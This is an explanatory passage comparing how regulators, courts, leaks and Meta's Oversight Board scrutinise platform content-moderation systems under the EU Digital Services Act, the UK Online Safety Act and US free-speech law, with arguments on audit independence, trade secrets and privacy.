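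An audit will play a larger part in checking X's changes. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to improve the archive and researchers' access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to make the improvements and must then submit an independent audit of them. It must also carry out all the auditor's recommendations, whereas a platform can reject recommendations from its ordinary yearly audit if it explains why.

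The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered the proposed audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must consider. Given X's record with auditors, the Board's caution seems reasonable.

European courts can force changes too. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over users' right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, and Meta had to change the design of Facebook and Instagram in the Netherlands. According to Fabbri, Meta offered no technical justification for the old design at the first hearing. The EU's highest court has not yet decided how far people can enforce the DSA through private lawsuits.

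### Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers far more companies than the DSA's rules for the largest platforms. A government estimate cited by Terzis and colleagues put the number at about 25,000. All of them must assess the risk of illegal content on their services, and those whose services children are likely to use must also assess the risks to children. The largest services must complete a third assessment, about tools that give adults more control over what they see. Companies must consider their algorithms in each assessment.

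Ofcom's guidance encourages larger services to use evidence such as results from their moderation systems and the findings of outside audits. Its codes of practice for illegal content, in force since March 2025, already recommend the speed and accuracy targets that appear in the 2026 draft. Neither the codes nor the draft sets a minimum accuracy. A company may choose other measures if it can show that they meet its legal duties. Ofcom would expect to see a record like the hypothetical platform's 75% criterion and 70% result, but the platform would also have to explain what it was doing about the gap.

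The UK's Online Safety Act doesn't require a yearly independent audit, but it lets Ofcom order a "skilled person's report", in which an expert investigates a possible breach or helps Ofcom understand a risk. Ofcom either appoints the expert or approves one proposed by the company, and the company pays. Ofcom can also carry out its own inspections and audits, but has said it will normally keep these powers for more serious cases.

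Terzis and colleagues point out that the act contains little about the expert's independence, which makes Ofcom's choice of expert important. A targeted report could still be more useful than a yearly audit of dozens of duties. For example, Ofcom could ask an expert to spend a month finding out why the hypothetical platform's harassment system performs worse in one language.

Ofcom can demand information before using these powers. In October 2025, it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer two requests, one of which was for its illegal content risk assessment. By then, 4chan had sued Ofcom in a US court, arguing that the regulator was violating Americans' right to free speech.

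### Free speech and disclosure in the United States

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies, as well as people, speak. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company express a view on a controversial subject.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, X challenged a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, harassment and disinformation, and to give figures on their enforcement. In September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because deciding what counts as hate speech means taking a position on a disputed political question. California settled the case in February 2025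 and agreed not to enforce the requirements.

The ruling leaves room for some disclosure laws, and the judges suggested that a narrower one might require a company to release a sample of removed posts without explaining its reasons. An auditor could then check those posts against the published rules. A law requiring precision figures for spam would probably be easier to defend than one requiring them for hate speech. But an American state law that copied the DSA's detailed reporting requirements on moderation would face serious legal challenges.

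In the United States, internal findings more often become public through lawsuits and leaks. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and these may become public when a lawyer quotes them in a court filing. Employees can also take documents to officials or journalists. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal pages to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and the Wall Street Journal based a series of articles on them.

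Santa Clara County's 2026 lawsuit over scam ads, which cites the leaked Meta documents, shows how a leak can lead to a case. The county still has to prove its allegations. If the case gets far enough, the county's lawyers can demand the data behind the leaked estimates, and both sides could then test Meta's objection that the documents were selective.

Lawsuits can also produce change without a judgment. In August 2026, Meta agreed in a settlement to "sweeping limits" on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram in some US states, according to The Local's *EU demands Meta to protect our kids after US settlement* (2026). A month earlier, the European Commission had preliminarily found that Meta did not adequately assess the risks of its platforms' addictive design (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). After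 the settlement, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission expected Meta to offer commitments in Europe too.

### How the Oversight Board gets answers from Meta

The Oversight Board can't inspect Meta's databases, so when it takes a case, it sends the company written questions. Its decisions usually state how many Meta answered. A question alone can prompt Meta to act, as when the company added a deepfake to a hash database only after the Board asked about it. But Meta can withhold information or forbid the Board to publish it, which is why the number of wrongful removals in the Colombian cartoon case remains secret.

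Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The Board's recommendations about policies and software are not binding, but Meta has promised to respond to them publicly within 60 days. The Board then tracks what Meta does about each one, separating changes confirmed by published information from those Meta only says it has made.

The case of the Instagram post about breast cancer led to one of the few recommendations with a measured effect. The Oversight Board advised Meta to get better at detecting text in images, and Meta introduced the change in July 2021, about six months after the decision. The change sent 2,500 extra posts to human review in 30 days. That figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers restored or left up, or how many harmless posts about breast cancer the software still removed. An internal auditor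 could find the first number by following the 2,500 posts through the logs, and estimate the second by checking a sample of the removals.

### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Access to evidence | Power to compel change | Speed | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, explanations of algorithms, inspections | Binding commitments, orders, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | 19 months from opening the Temu case to the fine; 31 months to Meta's commitments | Press releases, but most evidence stays secret |
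| Ofcom | Documents, expert reports, inspections and audits | Orders, and fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | About four months to investigate and fine 4chan for not answering | Announces investigations and fines, but needn't publish expert reports |
| US courts and leaks | Whatever employees leak or a court makes the company hand over | Court orders, damages and settlements | Often years, though a leak can make news in days | Potentially very high, but courts can seal documents |
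| Oversight Board | Meta's answers to questions | Binding for individual posts only | About six months from the breast cancer decision to the software change | Publishes its decisions and recommendations |

The 4chan case was unusually simple, so it is weak evidence of how long Ofcom would take to judge a complicated moderation system. The Commission's cases also vary widely in difficulty.

The Commission or Ofcom could demand the hypothetical platform's figure of 18,000 wrongful removals a day and the sample it was based on. An American plaintiff could get the figure only through a leak or a lawsuit that reached discovery. A body like the Oversight Board might choose one of the 18,000 posts, restore it and ask whether the same mistake had affected others, but the platform could decline to give a number.

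The routes can also make up for one another's weaknesses. A regulator can use a leaked document to work out what to ask for, and can check whether the document gives a fair picture. The Board is good at explaining why an individual decision was wrong, which a statistical audit might miss.

### Should the law compel outside scrutiny?

*Making Audits Meaningful* (Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar) argues that the law should require outside audits of moderation algorithms because companies disclose too little voluntarily. Regulators can compel companies to hand over data that independent researchers can only request. The paper also argues that publishing code is not enough, as X's partial release showed, because auditors need to know what the developers assumed, which data they used and what effects the system has.

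Four conditions have been proposed for a useful audit: independence from the company and the state, access to the evidence, public disclosure, and enough money and expertise. The DSA does best on access, at least as the law is written. It does worse on independence, because the platform chooses and pays its auditor. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues suggest that a public authority or a body representing several interests could accredit auditors. Terzis and colleagues add that the same firm may also audit the platform's financial accounts, which could make it reluctant to publish a damaging opinion on the platform's algorithms.

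A legal order to hire an auditor can achieve little. In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to submit to outside audits of how it oversaw the security of other companies' apps. According to Bloch-Wehba and colleagues, the auditor, PwC, referred only to Facebook's public policies in its report.

The most serious objection to compulsory scrutiny is that governments could use it to influence what people say. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite Russia, where internet regulation has helped the state increase control and surveillance. Officials could influence speech without ordering any removals. If a regulator penalised the hypothetical platform only for the 8,000 harassing posts it misses, the easiest response would be to lower the removal threshold and delete more permitted speech. If the regulator penalised only wrongful removals, the platform could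 raise the threshold and leave more victims exposed.

Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring platforms to measure both kinds of error and by publishing the demands they make of platforms. Officials should also leave lawful but unpopular opinions alone. These steps would make political pressure easier to detect, though they would not satisfy an American court if the required report still made a company define hate speech. Governments that oppose regulation can also apply such pressure. Vergnolle notes American efforts to make the EU scale back enforcement of the DSA.

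Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse scrutiny altogether. Bloch-Wehba and colleagues propose different levels of access, so that an auditor could inspect a model that competitors never see, while the public would receive the error rates and a description of the method. Regulators should be as careful about claiming secrecy themselves. Fabbri observes that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the Commission's evidence against X, so protecting business secrets doesn't fully explain why the Commission kept the decision confidential.

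Privacy is harder to protect, because an auditor has to read a post to judge whether removing it was right. The sample of 10,000 posts that the hypothetical platform left up might include messages in closed groups about someone's illness or divorce. The auditor could read them on the company's premises with names removed and leave with only the labels, but a post can identify its writer even without a name.

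End-to-end encrypted messages can't be sampled in this way, since the company can't read them either. Checking them would require software that scans messages on people's own phones. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must obtain a skilled person's report before ordering a service to use such technology against child sexual abuse. Terzis and colleagues cite researchers who had earlier reviewed tools for detecting abuse in encrypted services and found that nobody could effectively audit those tools.
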